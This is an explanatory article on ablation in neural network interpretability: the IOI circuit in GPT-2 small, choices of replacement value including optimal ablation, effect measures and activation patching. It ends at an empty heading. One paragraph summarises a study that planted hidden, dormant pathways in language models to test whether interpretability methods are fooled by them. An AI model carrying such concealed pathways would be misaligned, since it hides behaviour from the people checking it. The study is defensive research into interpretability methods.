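# Ablation in neural networks: finding the components behind a behaviour and testing whether sparse models keep them

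## Components, circuits and what an ablation experiment does

Ablation is a method for finding out what the parts of a neural network do. An experimenter switches off one part of a trained network or overwrites its value, then runs the network on some input and compares the output with that of the intact network. The idea comes from neuroscience, where researchers inferred the function of a brain region from the abilities that disappeared when surgeons removed it. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken et al., 2025) credits the word's use for technical systems to Newell, who argued that even a system's designers often do not know how much each module contributes.

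In language models, ablation helps to establish which parts carry out a given behaviour, such as choosing the right name to end a sentence. It can also help test whether a modified model still computes its answers as the original did. Engineers often make a model sparser, so that more of its weights are zero, or train a smaller copy of it, and the new model may give the same answers through a different computation. Comparing outputs cannot reveal this, so researchers have to repeat on the new model the interventions that located the behaviour in the original. Any weakness in those interventions also weakens the test.

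### How a transformer computes its output

Most of this work is on transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and much of it is on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model small enough to examine part by part.

A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, that encodes which token it is and where it stands. From then on the vector at each position serves as a running total. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this total the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream ("reads" from it) and adds the result back ("writes" to it). At the end of the network, therefore:

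final stream = token and position vectors + all attention-head outputs + all MLP outputs

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by one MLP block. Standard code stacks the results of a layer's heads and multiplies them by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to running each head independently and adding the outputs. An experimenter can therefore remove one of the 144 heads and leave the others in place.

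Heads move information between positions. For the current token, a head computes weights over that token and the earlier ones by matching a "query" vector from the current position against a "key" vector from each position. The head "attends" to tokens with large weights. It then takes a weighted average of information from these positions and writes the result at the current position. The head computes where to attend separately from what to copy, so an intervention can change one without the other.

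An MLP block works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. Each neuron computes a single number from the stream and adds to the stream a fixed vector scaled by that number.

Before a head or an MLP block processes the stream, a normalisation called LayerNorm shifts the vector to a mean of zero and rescales it to a standard size. This happens once more before the output. The rescaling depends on the whole vector, so removing one term from the sum slightly changes the weight of all the others. After the last normalisation, the model multiplies the stream by a final matrix to get one score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

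### Components, circuits and mechanisms

A component is any part of the network that an experimenter can intervene on separately, such as a head, an MLP block, a neuron, a weight, or a learned direction in the residual stream. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends starting with coarse units, such as the whole stream at one layer and position, then moving to finer ones. Ablation replaces a component's value during a forward pass (one run from input to output) so that the component no longer carries its normal information. The simplest replacement is zero, but it is often not the best.

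Researchers can draw a network as a graph, with its components as points and the flow of information between them as arrows. A circuit is a subset of that graph that researchers propose as the part of the model that produces a given behaviour. Every component adds to the same stream, so a head in layer 2 can feed a head in layer 9 directly. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* that many researchers therefore draw arrows between non-adjacent layers. A proposed circuit must still pass tests of whether it is sufficient and necessary for the behaviour.

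The mechanism is the sequence of internal computations by which the model actually produces the behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, treats a circuit as a way of describing a mechanism. The distinction matters because a description can be incomplete or wrong. The term "mechanism" has a longer history in the philosophy of science, where, according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), a mechanistic explanation identifies a system's parts, their causal interactions and their organisation, and investigators alter the parts piecemeal to learn what each contributes. *Mechanistic?* (2024) records a narrower usage among some researchers, which requires an explanation to trace the complete causal pathway from input to output. The best-known circuit in a language model does not meet this requirement because its discoverers left out the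 MLP blocks.

### One ablation, from prompt to output

That circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI), a task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. "John", the subject, is the wrong answer and occurs twice. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) still cite IOI as a canonical task.

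The usual score is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a worked example for a software library that exposes a model's internal values, reports logits of 18.09 for "Mary" and 15.35 for "John" on one such sentence, a difference of 2.74. Their probabilities are 70.07% and 4.54%, a ratio of about fifteen to one, and the logit difference is the natural logarithm of that ratio. The second-highest logit, 15.38, belongs to "the". The logit difference deliberately ignores such words because whether a name should come next is a separate question from which name it should be.

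Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 over 100,000 sentences from 15 templates, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. These figures depend on the sentences as well as the model. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) reports 2.94 and 94.8% for GPT-2 on 300 sentences with a smaller set of names.

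The ablation experiment compares two runs of the model. The TransformerLens demonstration uses eight prompts, made from four sentences in two versions each, with the repeated name swapped so that any general bias towards the more common name cancels out. The intact model scores an average logit difference of 3.55. In the second run, the experimenter ablates one component, here head 9 of layer 9, written L9H9 (counting from zero). All earlier layers compute what they did before. At the last token, "to", the code overwrites the head's result with zeros, so that the head adds nothing to the stream there. Every later head and MLP block then computes its output from a stream that lacks this term, and the model produces new logits. The average difference falls by 0.63 to 2.92, and the typical odds in favour of the right name drop from about 35 to 1 to about 19 to 1.

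In the intact run, the vector L9H9 wrote accounted for 2.99 of the score of 3.55, so 0.63 should not be read as the head's contribution. Plain subtraction would have predicted a score of 0.57 after the ablation. LayerNorm explains little of the gap between the predicted and measured scores, since it enlarged the remaining terms by only about 4%. Most of the gap comes from later heads whose outputs change once L9H9 adds nothing, which is a standing problem when measuring importance by ablation.

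### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small

L9H9 is one of 26 heads in the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by working backwards from the logits. They sorted the heads into seven classes, and the table shows where each class acts in the sentence about Mary and John.

| Head class | Heads | Writes at | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | L2H2, L4H11 | "went" | first "John" |
| Duplicate-token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | second "John" | first "John" |
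| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | second "John" | "went" |
| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | final "to" | second "John" |
| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | final "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | final "to" | "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | final "to" | varies from head to head |

The circuit's rule is to find the names, discard any that occurs twice and output the one that is left. The duplicate-token heads link the second "John" to the first. Induction heads make the same link indirectly. The previous-token heads record at "went" that the token before it was "John", and the induction heads then match the second "John" against that record. Both routes mark the second "John" as a repeat and store the name's earlier position there.

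The S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) carry this signal to the final "to", where it enters the name movers' queries and reduces their attention to "John". The name movers therefore attend to "Mary" and copy it by writing a vector that raises its logit. Negative name movers attend in much the same way but write with the opposite sign, which lowers the logit of the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculated that this keeps the model from incurring a large loss when it is confidently wrong, but did not test this. Backup name movers normally do little of the copying but take it over when an experimenter ablates the regular name movers.

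The evidence for the name movers' role is direct. Wang and colleagues computed what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. For all three name movers, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. They also replaced the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads with outputs from altered sentences. When the replacement outputs carried the right subject but the wrong position, the mean logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99. When both the subject and the position were wrong, it fell to −3.16, so the model favoured the wrong name almost as strongly as it normally favours the right one. The S-inhibition heads evidently pass on the subject's position more than its name. It is less certain what the duplicate-token and induction heads write, and Wang and colleagues list several checks that they omitted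 for lack of time.

Under this account, the model depends on spotting the repeated name, so a second mention of the other name should lower its score. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause. The logit difference dropped to 1.23, and the model scored the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time. An extra mention of the subject instead left the difference at 3.64, so the added sentence alone does not explain the drop. They concede that someone could have thought of such examples without knowing the circuit.

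The circuit also omits the MLP blocks, which is a more serious gap. Ablating any single block after the first did little harm, but ablating all of them together lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The 26 heads therefore depend on neurons outside the circuit, and a model could keep all 26 and still lose the behaviour.

### Ablation and pruning

Pruning also sets parts of a trained network to zero, and within a single forward pass the arithmetic can be identical, but the two methods differ in purpose and in how long the change lasts. Hütten and colleagues point out that pruning aims to produce a smaller, more efficient model, usually without regard to which component a deleted weight belonged to. An ablation lasts only as long as the experiment. In TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, zeroing one head in the first layer of GPT-2 small raised the loss (the average penalty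 for poor next-token predictions) on a sentence from 3.999 to 5.453. The library then removed the intervention, and the weights never changed. An increase like this is useful to someone trying to explain the model, but would lead someone trying to shrink it to cut elsewhere.

Machine-learning papers use the word in another sense. In their "ablation studies", researchers usually train a model without some module to show that the module was worth adding. This tests whether training can work without the module, but a finished network may still depend on it heavily. For example, the designers of DETR, a transformer that locates objects in images, found that average precision fell by 3.9 percentage points when they removed the whole encoder before training, and by 8.2 points when they took predictions from the first decoder block instead of the last. Hütten and colleagues therefore expected the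 decoder's attention to be more sensitive than the encoder's. But in the finished network, zeroing half of the encoder's attention weights lowered a score for the placement of boxes by 39 points, while doing the same to the attention that links decoder to encoder lowered it by 26. The two sets of experiments therefore ranked the encoder and decoder differently, although the sizes of the drops can't be compared because the scores were different.

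Pruning, unlike ablation, produces a new model to use in place of its dense parent, the ordinary trained model it came from. Developers may delete individual weights or entire heads and neurons. Faumi and Sumanathilaka observe that developers then judge the result almost entirely by its accuracy and its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text. Neither score measures how the model reaches its answers. The same doubt applies to distilled models, which learn to imitate a larger one, and to sparse substitutes built to stand in for a dense model. A network with redundant parts can lose the components that used to produce an answer and still reach the same answer through others. The backup name movers are evidence that GPT-2 small has such parts.

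## What to put in place of a removed component

When an experimenter zeroes a head, the later layers process the zero as they would any other output. If the head never outputs anything near zero on real text, some of the damage comes from the zero itself and is not evidence of what the head contributes. Researchers have therefore tried several other replacements, and a component's measured importance can differ several-fold between them.

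### The replacement values

A(x) is the value of component A on input x, and X′ is another input drawn at random from the same task, independently of x. E[ ] is the average over draws of X′.

| Method | Value in place of A(x) | What the component still carries about x |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | nothing |
| Mean | E[A(X′)] | nothing |
| Resample | A(X′) | nothing |
| Counterfactual | A(π(x)), where π(x) is an altered version of x | whatever x and π(x) share |
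| Counterfactual mean | E[A(π(X′))] | nothing |
| Gaussian noise | A(x) + random noise | a blurred copy |
| Optimal | a*, the constant that gives the lowest expected loss | nothing |

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call a method total ablation if the replacement is statistically independent of the input, and partial ablation if it is not. Counterfactual ablation is partial. On the IOI task, for example, the experimenter swaps Mary and John for two other names, but the sentence keeps its length, verbs and word order, so the component can still pass on that information. Adding Gaussian noise is also partial, because the original value remains in the sum. The other five methods are total.

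Replacing a component's output with its mean can preserve information about the prompt. If the experimenter averages separately at each token position, and only one prompt in the dataset reaches the last position, the mean there is that prompt's own value. Li and Janson avoid this problem by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

Mean and zero ablation also remove different parts of a component's output. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average over a reference dataset and the variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. The names of the methods also vary between papers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses "resample ablation" for swapping in the component's output on a paired, altered input, which is listed as counterfactual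 ablation in the table above.

### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. Deletion removes information about the input that later layers would have used. Spoofing inserts false or inconsistent information. The new value may fit some other input, so the model answers as if it had received that one. It may also clash with the values of the intact components, giving later layers a combination that never occurred in training.

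They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs, relies on one component to tell them apart, and gives the correct label 100% probability each time. Without the component's information, the reasonable output is 50% for each label. The loss, measured as KL divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another), is then log 2, or about 0.69. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the model gives the wrong label 100% probability and the loss is infinite.

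Two small calculations show how the usual methods mix these harms. Suppose a component takes the value 9 or 11 with equal probability, and the loss is the squared difference between the replacement and the true value.

- Zero ablation gives (81 + 121)/2 = 101.
- Resampling inserts the right value half the time, with a loss of 0, and otherwise misses by 2, with a loss of 4. The average is 2.
- The mean, 10, always misses by 1, so the loss is 1.

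No constant gives a lower loss than the mean here, so the loss of 1 comes from losing the information about which value the component took. Zero ablation adds another 100 only because zero is far from any value the component produces. A researcher who used zero would conclude that the component matters a hundred times more than it does.

In the second case the component is always −1 or +1, and the rest of the model uses only its absolute value, with a loss of (|a| − 1)². The absolute value is always 1, so the component gives the model no information, and the loss after ablation should be 0. Resampling gives this result because it always inserts −1 or +1, and so does the best constant, which can be either of those values. Mean ablation gives a loss of 1 because it inserts the mean, 0, which is a value the component never takes.

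The mean did well in the first case because, as Li and Janson state more generally, it is the best constant replacement when the loss is squared error and the later computation is linear in the component's value. Taking an absolute value is not linear, and neither is most of the computation after a component in a transformer.

A single replacement can even have opposite effects on different prompts. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied models that judge statements true or false, and paired each statement with a version that has the opposite answer. They place any replacement value v on a scale

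λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

where m is the midpoint between the component's values on the two statements, and Δ is its value on the partner minus its value on the current statement. At λ = 1 the component is intact, at 0 it does not distinguish the two statements, and at −1 it has its partner's value. If the component from the first calculation takes 9 on the true statement and 11 on the false one, zero ablation gives λ = 10 for the true statement and λ = −10 for the false one. It makes the signal ten times stronger in one case and reverses it at ten times the strength in the other. The mean gives 0 for both, but only because there is a single pair. With many pairs the midpoints differ, and any fixed constant lands at a different λ on each prompt. Ahmad and colleagues treat each pair's own midpoint as neutral. That value depends on the input, so it is a partial ablation and keeps whatever the two statements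 have in common.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson propose to measure a component's importance by how well the model could still have done on a task without any information from that component. Let M(x) be the model's normal output and M(x, a) its output when the experimenter sets the component to a. The loss gap of a constant a is

g(a) = E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

where L is the KL divergence between the ablated and the intact model's predictions. Optimal ablation uses the constant a* that makes g(a) as small as possible.

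They prove that no total ablation method has a smaller gap. Any such method picks the replacement value a from some distribution without regard to the input. For zero and mean ablation, that distribution contains a single value. The method's gap is the average of g(a) over the distribution, which can't be lower than g(a*), the smallest value of g. The proof does not cover counterfactual ablation or noise, because a replacement that varies with the input could suit each input well enough to bring the gap below g(a*).

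Any damage a total method does beyond the optimal gap must then come from spoofing, since a* gives later layers no more information about the input and still does less damage. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson approximate it by starting from the mean and adjusting the constant by gradient descent, with the model's weights fixed.

They compared the methods on IOI by ablating every head and MLP block of GPT-2 small in turn:

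| Method | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical component, optimal ablation avoided about two-thirds of the mean-ablation gap and nearly nine-tenths of the zero-ablation gap. The methods also ranked components differently. Li and Janson regard counterfactual ablation as the best of the older methods where suitable pairs of inputs exist, and optimal ablation came closest to its ranking. This is only modest support for optimal ablation, because counterfactual ablation on this task removes the names and leaves the rest of the sentence in place. The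 gaps from the two methods also differ more than the median suggests. For half of the components, the counterfactual gap is at most about 1.13 times the optimal one, but its average is more than eight times as large, so the other half must account for the difference.

### Results for circuits and factual recall

To test a whole circuit, experimenters ablate everything outside it, so spoofing from thousands of replacements can add up. Li and Janson represented GPT-2 small as a graph with 32,491 connections and searched for small subsets that reproduce the model's predictions while the other connections carry replacement values. Their search method, uniform gradient sampling, can fit the constants for optimal ablation while it selects the connections. On IOI, the best circuits with 1,000 connections had 32% lower loss under optimal ablation than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than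 under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. Optimal ablation also gave the lowest losses on Greater-Than, a task in which the model must complete "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year.

Some of their improvement over earlier circuits comes from the search and would have appeared with any replacement. With counterfactual ablation, the same search found an IOI circuit of 385 connections, 52% fewer than the smallest comparable circuit from ACDC, Conmy and colleagues' automated method.

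Li and Janson also scored the circuits that researchers had found by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the manual circuit's on IOI and 42% lower on Greater-Than. Under the other replacements, circuits with fewer connections than the manual ones had losses 84–85% lower on IOI and 70–84% lower on Greater-Than. Li and Janson argue that people chose the manual circuits with a detailed understanding of the model, so a measure that rates these circuits as nearly optimal is probably the better one. Another possible explanation is that the fitted constants make up for whatever a manual circuit lacks.

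In factual recall, the choice of replacement affected where a fact seemed to be stored. Causal tracing corrupts the subject of a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", then restores the normal value of a few components and records how much of the right answer's lost probability returns. It normally corrupts the subject with Gaussian noise, but Li and Janson also used optimal constants, which they fitted to minimise the loss that remained after the restoration. In the larger GPT-2 XL, the best window of five attention layers at the last token recovered 20.2% under noise and 42.6% under optimal constants. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 7.0% under noise and 1.7% under constants. The fitting partly explains the high peak, but Li and Janson tested the constants on held-out prompts, and the low scores in the middle layers show that fitting does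 not raise every score.

They also replaced the last-token output of every attention layer after a given depth with a constant. In GPT-2 XL, the loss fell below 0.01 when the replacement started at around layer 35 of 48 or later. Beyond that point, attention evidently brings the last token little information that affects the prediction.

### Whether the lowest loss is the right measure

The proof establishes that a* gives the smallest gap. Whether the smallest gap measures importance depends on choices that the proof takes for granted.

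The loss compares the ablated model's predictions with the intact model's and ignores the correct answers. This seems right for a method meant to explain a model. If the experimenter scored on correct answers, an IOI circuit without the negative name movers could score higher than the full model, even though it would leave out part of what the model does.

The assumption that only information about the input counts is harder to defend. Suppose a head writes the same vector on every input and later layers depend on that vector. Mean and optimal ablation both give the head zero importance, because a constant replaces it perfectly. But pruning the head also deletes the vector, so the model may fail. Zero ablation is the better guide to that outcome. One kind of pruning, which Li and Janson describe, is the exception because it replaces each removed block with a trained constant. This is almost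 the same as optimal ablation, although its purpose is to keep the smaller model accurate.

Testing the worst replacement instead of the best can also make sense, because a small optimal gap shows only that some constant can stand in for the component, not that the component's value makes no difference. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses this stricter standard. It splits a model's weight matrices into many small parts and estimates which parts the model needs for each input. The rest should be removable to any degree and in any combination. There are too many combinations to test, so the method samples some at random and uses gradient ascent to search for the most harmful ones. Removing all the supposedly unneeded parts together would be a weaker test, since two parts that cancel each other could pass it even if removing either one alone changed the output. The worst case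 is a more convincing test of whether a component is irrelevant, while optimal ablation is better for measuring how much the model loses without the component's information.

Li and Janson acknowledge that even for that question, the optimal gap does not measure deletion alone. If a component always carries strong and exact information, later layers may treat every constant as specific information about the input rather than as missing information. The gap then still includes some spoofing.

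### Whether fitted constants add help of their own

The opposite error is that the constants may improve the model's performance by more than avoiding spoofing would. The risk is small when ablating one head, because the experimenter fits only 64 numbers per position. It is greater in a circuit test, which ablates nearly everything. Even if each component has the same constant at every position, the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small together have about 18,000 adjustable numbers.

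Li and Janson reply that constants cannot carry information about the input or perform new computations, so the ablated model is always strictly less capable than the original. This is true, but a constant can still push a later neuron past its threshold or change where a later head attends, and so activate a route that the intact model does not normally use. They concede that this could happen when a model has several routes to the same answer, but consider it unlikely on complex tasks because dormant routes would waste capacity. Yet the backup name movers in GPT-2 small are an alternative route on the task that Li and Janson studied.

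To test the worry, they compared their circuits with random ones of similar size:

| Replacement on IOI | Loss of random circuits | Loss of selected circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | 6.527 | 1.779 |
| Mean | 4.529 | 0.264 |
| Counterfactual | 4.264 | 0.191 |
| Optimal | 2.723 | 0.176 |

The constants did not turn random circuits into working ones, which rules out the most damaging version of the objection. They did lower the random circuits' loss by 40% compared with the mean. This may be because they spoof less, but a constant could also help in a simpler way, for instance by raising the scores of all names at once, which brings the output closer to the model's normal predictions without using the sentence. Li and Janson also fitted these constants for only 200 batches instead of the usual 10,000, although a check on a smaller sample suggested that more training would not help the random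 circuits much. Random circuits are also a weak baseline. A circuit missing only its S-inhibition heads would better test whether constants can make up for a specific missing component.

More recent evidence, from a different kind of fitted intervention, suggests that optimisation finds dormant routes if they exist. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stay inactive on every test prompt, so the models behave as before. They then trained distributed alignment search, which looks for a direction in the residual stream whose value, when swapped between two inputs, also swaps the answer. In the versions where the planted pathways visibly pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, 81–100% of the method's successes on a pronoun task depended mainly on those pathways.

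In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, however, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on a grammar task, but only after Liu and Chen excluded the directions the model normally uses from the search. Their check can miss a route where each neuron stays within its normal range but the combination is abnormal. The method they tested also passes information from one input to another, which replacing a component with a constant can't do. The risk therefore looks modest for circuits in GPT-2 small, but these results don't establish the same for larger models.

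### What later studies use

Few later studies have adopted optimal ablation. Where inputs come in natural pairs, researchers mostly use counterfactual values. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, gives the usual reason, that each component then takes only values it would produce on some input. It adds that the choice of pair largely defines the task. For example, if the altered IOI sentence replaces one name at random, the experiment tests how the model picks the right name over a random one.

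Replacing each component with a realistic value can still give the network an unrealistic overall state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a geometric example. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin, including the points (r, 0) and (0, r). Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. The mismatch is harmless if later layers ignore it, but misleading if it activates a pathway that natural inputs do not. Li and Janson point out that almost any intervention creates an unnatural combination, because a network's components are so closely related. In their view, this matters only if the later computation responds to it.

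Counterfactual ablation also needs two inputs that line up token by token. "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of" don't line up because "not" shifts every later token by one position. For tasks like this, and for ordinary text, Li and Janson expect a single constant for every position to be more practical.

Mueller and colleagues included optimal constants as a baseline, but fitting them was too slow for the larger models. On IOI in GPT-2 small, they used one search method with three replacements and measured how far the resulting circuits were from the full model, where 0 is a perfect match. Counterfactual values scored 0.03, the mean 0.29 and optimal constants 0.30. This is a weak test of optimal ablation because they fitted the constants separately from the circuit to save computation, and they scored every circuit with counterfactual ablation,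 which they acknowledge favours circuits found with it. They also tried the three replacements on a small model trained to contain a known circuit, where they could check the search's ranking of connections against that circuit. There the mean scored 0.78, optimal constants 0.77 and counterfactual values 0.73, where 1 is perfect.

Other studies use a mean or zero because it is simple or suits their question. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) sets everything outside a circuit to its dataset mean. *Thinking Sparks!* uses zero because the versions of mean ablation it tried barely separated important heads from unimportant ones. It treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs the head in some way. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also uses zero, but calls this value arbitrary and repeats its main experiments with the mean over altered inputs.

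The choice of replacement value sometimes matters little. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that replacing five heads in Llama-3.1-8B with zero lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 40.6 points, and replacing them with the mean lowered it by 36.3, a difference within the spread between runs. The choice can matter a lot when most of the network is ablated. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) selects circuits using counterfactual values. When the mean was used instead, two circuits for completing Python documentation had an accuracy of 0.00, while a third still reached 0.92.

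A better replacement value does not fix every measurement error. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to identify the backup heads of the IOI circuit by ablating heads one at a time. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.603 with zero, 0.691 with resampling, 0.699 with Gaussian values and 0.753 with the mean. Ranking the heads by their effect after other heads had been ablated scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with all four replacement values.

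## Measuring how much one component matters

The earlier ablation of the name mover L9H9 gave two values for its importance, 2.99 from the vector it wrote and 0.63 from the drop in logit difference after its removal. Both are correct. The first measures the head's effect with the rest of the network held fixed, while the second includes how later components change in response to the ablation.

### The main measures

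The simplest measure is the change in some score after an ablation. The loss can be computed on any text and covers every kind of prediction the component helps with, while the logit difference covers only the choice between two answers. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several scores and trusting the logit difference most when the scores disagree, because components add to it almost linearly. Adding 2 to the right answer's logit always adds 2 to the logit difference, but it can raise the answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. However, if a model strongly favours the wrong answer, indiscriminate damage to the model will lower that answer's logit and look like an improvement, so Heimersheim and Nanda also advise checking the two logits separately.

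To compare results across prompts or models, researchers often use a normalised recovery score. The experimenter starts from a corrupted run, in which the model gets the answer wrong, and restores one component to its normal value:

recovery = (score after restoring − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

A recovery of 0 means restoring the component made no difference, and 1 means it brought back the full clean-run score. If the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 0 after restoring, recovery is 0.5, although the model then gives the two names equal logits. Recovery can also fall below 0 or rise above 1, and it becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted scores are close.

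KL divergence compares the model's whole output distribution before and after the intervention. It includes changes that the logit difference leaves out, many of them unrelated to the task. It is never negative, so it can't show whether a component was helping or hurting.

Direct logit attribution needs no intervention. The experimenter takes the vector a component writes at the last token, divides it by the final normalisation factor σ from the intact run, and projects it onto the difference between the output vectors u of the two answers:

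attribution = (written vector / σ) · (u_right − u_wrong)

The final residual stream is the sum of what the components write to it, so their attributions add up to the logit difference, apart from a constant. A single run gives an attribution for every component, but it measures only the component's direct effect on the output.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses definitions from causal inference to relate these measures. Suppose an experimenter changes a component's value.

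- The total effect is the change in the output when all later components recompute their values. An ablation measures this.
- The direct effect is the change in the output when all other components keep their normal values. Direct logit attribution approximates this, with the sign reversed.
- The indirect effect is the change in the output when the component itself keeps its normal value, but the later components take the values they would have after the change.

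If the normalisation factor stays fixed, the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. For L9H9, the total effect is −0.63 and the direct effect is −2.99, so the indirect effect must be about +2.36. The later components therefore compensate for almost four-fifths of the head's direct effect.

Components at earlier tokens have no direct effect, because the model predicts the next word from the residual stream at the last token. Direct logit attribution therefore gives the IOI circuit's induction heads a value of zero, even though the name movers depend on their signal.

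### Path patching

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to measure the effect that travels along one route. The sender is a head, and the receiver can be the logits or one input of a later head, such as its query. The experimenter needs the original sentence and an altered one with three unrelated names, and proceeds as follows:

1. Run the model on both sentences and save the values of all heads.
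2. Run the original sentence again with the sender's value from the altered sentence. Hold all other heads at their original values, let the MLP blocks recompute, and record what reaches the receiver.
3. Run the original sentence once more, give the recorded input to the receiver alone, and let everything after it recompute.

The drop in logit difference measures how much the model relies on that route. The largest drops came from the three name movers when the logits were the receiver. Wang and colleagues then used the name movers' queries as the receiver and found the four S-inhibition heads, which had not stood out in the first search.

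These routes pass through MLP blocks, so the "direct" effect that Wang and colleagues measure includes any effect a head's output has through those blocks. McGrath and colleagues hold the MLP blocks fixed, so the two sets of figures are not interchangeable.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe another use of path patching, which is to distinguish between two cases. In the first, component A affects the output only through B. In the second, A affects the output directly, while B takes A's signal as input and strengthens or weakens it. Patching whole components gives the same result in both cases, but path patching finds a direct route from A to the output only in the second.

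### Corrupting a clean run and restoring a corrupted one

Activation patching replaces a component's value with the value it takes on another chosen input. An experimenter can insert a corrupted value into a clean run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising, to test whether the behaviour needs the component's normal value. Inserting a clean value into a corrupted run, which they call denoising, tests whether that value is enough to restore the behaviour.

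They illustrate the difference with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer detects the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words.

Corrupting the head, the neuron or the embedding of either word breaks the behaviour, so corruption identifies every part. Restoring identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head supplies "Nobel" but leaves the neuron without "Peace". Restoring the neuron is enough because its clean value already reflects the clean head and both clean words. In general, restoring a late component can recover a behaviour even when that component depends entirely on earlier ones, so a high recovery score doesn't show that the component produces the behaviour on its own.

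As with counterfactual ablation, patching in either direction traces only what differs between the two prompts. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of score and corruption method can also change the conclusions, although it tested only the restoring direction.

### Two components that overlap or depend on each other

Corrupting and restoring differ most when components do not act independently. Suppose components A and B produce a behaviour that scores 1 when both are intact and 0 when both are ablated. In the OR case either component is enough on its own, and in the AND case the model needs both.

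| Measurement | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Drop from ablating A alone | 0 | 1 |
| Drop from ablating B alone | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of the two drops | 0% | 200% |
| Drop from ablating both | 1 | 1 |
| Recovery from restoring A alone | 1 | 0 |
| Recovery from restoring B alone | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction | +1 | −1 |
| Shapley value of each | ½ | ½ |

If either of two components is enough to produce a behaviour (the OR case), ablating one at a time makes both look irrelevant. If both are needed (the AND case), it makes each look responsible for the whole behaviour. Restoring one at a time gives the opposite results, so a researcher who uses only one of the two methods will miss one kind of circuit.

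The interaction in the table is the drop from ablating both components minus the sum of the two individual drops. *Conditional Co-Ablation* extends this definition to larger sets of components. A positive interaction indicates that the components can compensate for each other, and a negative interaction indicates that they depend on each other.

Successive steps in a chain behave like the AND case. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads pass on a position signal from the duplicate-token and induction heads. When Wang and colleagues altered this signal in the outputs of the earlier heads, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they altered it in the S-inhibition heads. Adding the two effects would count the same signal twice.

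### Shapley values

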